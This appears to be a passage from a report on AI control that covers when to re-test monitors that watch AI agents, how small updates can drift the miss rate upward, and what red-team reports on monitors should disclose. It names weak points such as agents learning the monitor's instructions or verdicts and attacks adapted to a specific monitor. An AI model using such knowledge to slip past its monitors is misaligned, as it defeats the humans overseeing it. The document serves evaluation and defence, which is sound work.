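| New agent model, or more training for the old one | Skill, concealment and written reasoning | All attacks, with the new agent |
| New monitor model, instructions or threshold | Miss rate and false alarm rate | Stored attacks and harmless runs, then new adaptive attacks |
| New tools or permissions | Possible harms and the evidence they leave | Attacks that use the new access |
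| Longer runs, or summaries in place of the full history | How much of a run the monitor can read | Attacks and harmless runs in the new format |
| Agent gains access to the monitor's instructions or verdicts | The attacker's information | Attacks that use the same information |
| Somebody finds a new kind of attack | The highest known miss rate | That attack, adapted to this monitor |
| The monitor misses a real incident | The legitimacy argument | The argument first, then the test |

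Testing a new monitor on stored attacks takes few resources, but only a bad result is very informative. If the monitor misses many of them, the developer has a good reason not to use it. If it catches them all, it may still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

A developer that updates its monitor every week can't repeat months of red-teaming for each update. It could run the stored attacks after small updates and repeat the red-teaming after large ones. But small changes can add up. If each of ten updates raises the miss rate by half a percentage point, comparing consecutive versions may not show a clear decline, even though the total increase is five points. The developer should compare each version with both the previous one and the last one that went through a full test.

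A fixed expiry date also helps, because some changes go unnoticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate problems. A developer still has to act on the changes in the table between reports, since it could release a new agent the day after a test.

### What a report has to state

Readers can judge a miss rate only if they know how the evaluators produced it. A report should give at least the following:

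- **System:** the versions of the agent and monitor, the agent's permissions, what the monitor reads, and its threshold.
- **Attacker:** the model or people who made the attacks, what they knew about the monitor, and any powers that the real agent would lack.
- **Effort:** the number of attempts, training runs, edits or hours for each kind of attack, with the miss rate at several levels and a list of attempts that failed.
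- **What was held out:** which attack generators, monitors, tasks and settings the developers and the red team did not see in advance.
- **Outcomes:** the number of tasks and attacks, the share that succeeded or met a refusal, and what counted as a miss.
- **False alarms:** the rate at the same threshold, and the number and source of the harmless transcripts.
- **Uncertainty:** intervals that allow for shared tasks, repeated readings by the monitor and uncertainty in the threshold.
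- **Response:** coverage, the share of attacks that reach and pass human review, and the time to detection.
- **Decision:** what the result is meant to support, the highest acceptable miss rate, and the changes that would void it.

Separate results for each task and kind of attack are especially useful. An average miss rate of 24% could mean that the monitor misses about a quarter of every kind of attack, or that it is reliable on three tasks and poor on two. In the second case, a developer might deploy the agent without the permissions that those two tasks require.

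A developer can publish all of this without publishing the attacks. It may still want to withhold some details, and Apollo's terms at OpenAI show one way to handle this. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its findings.
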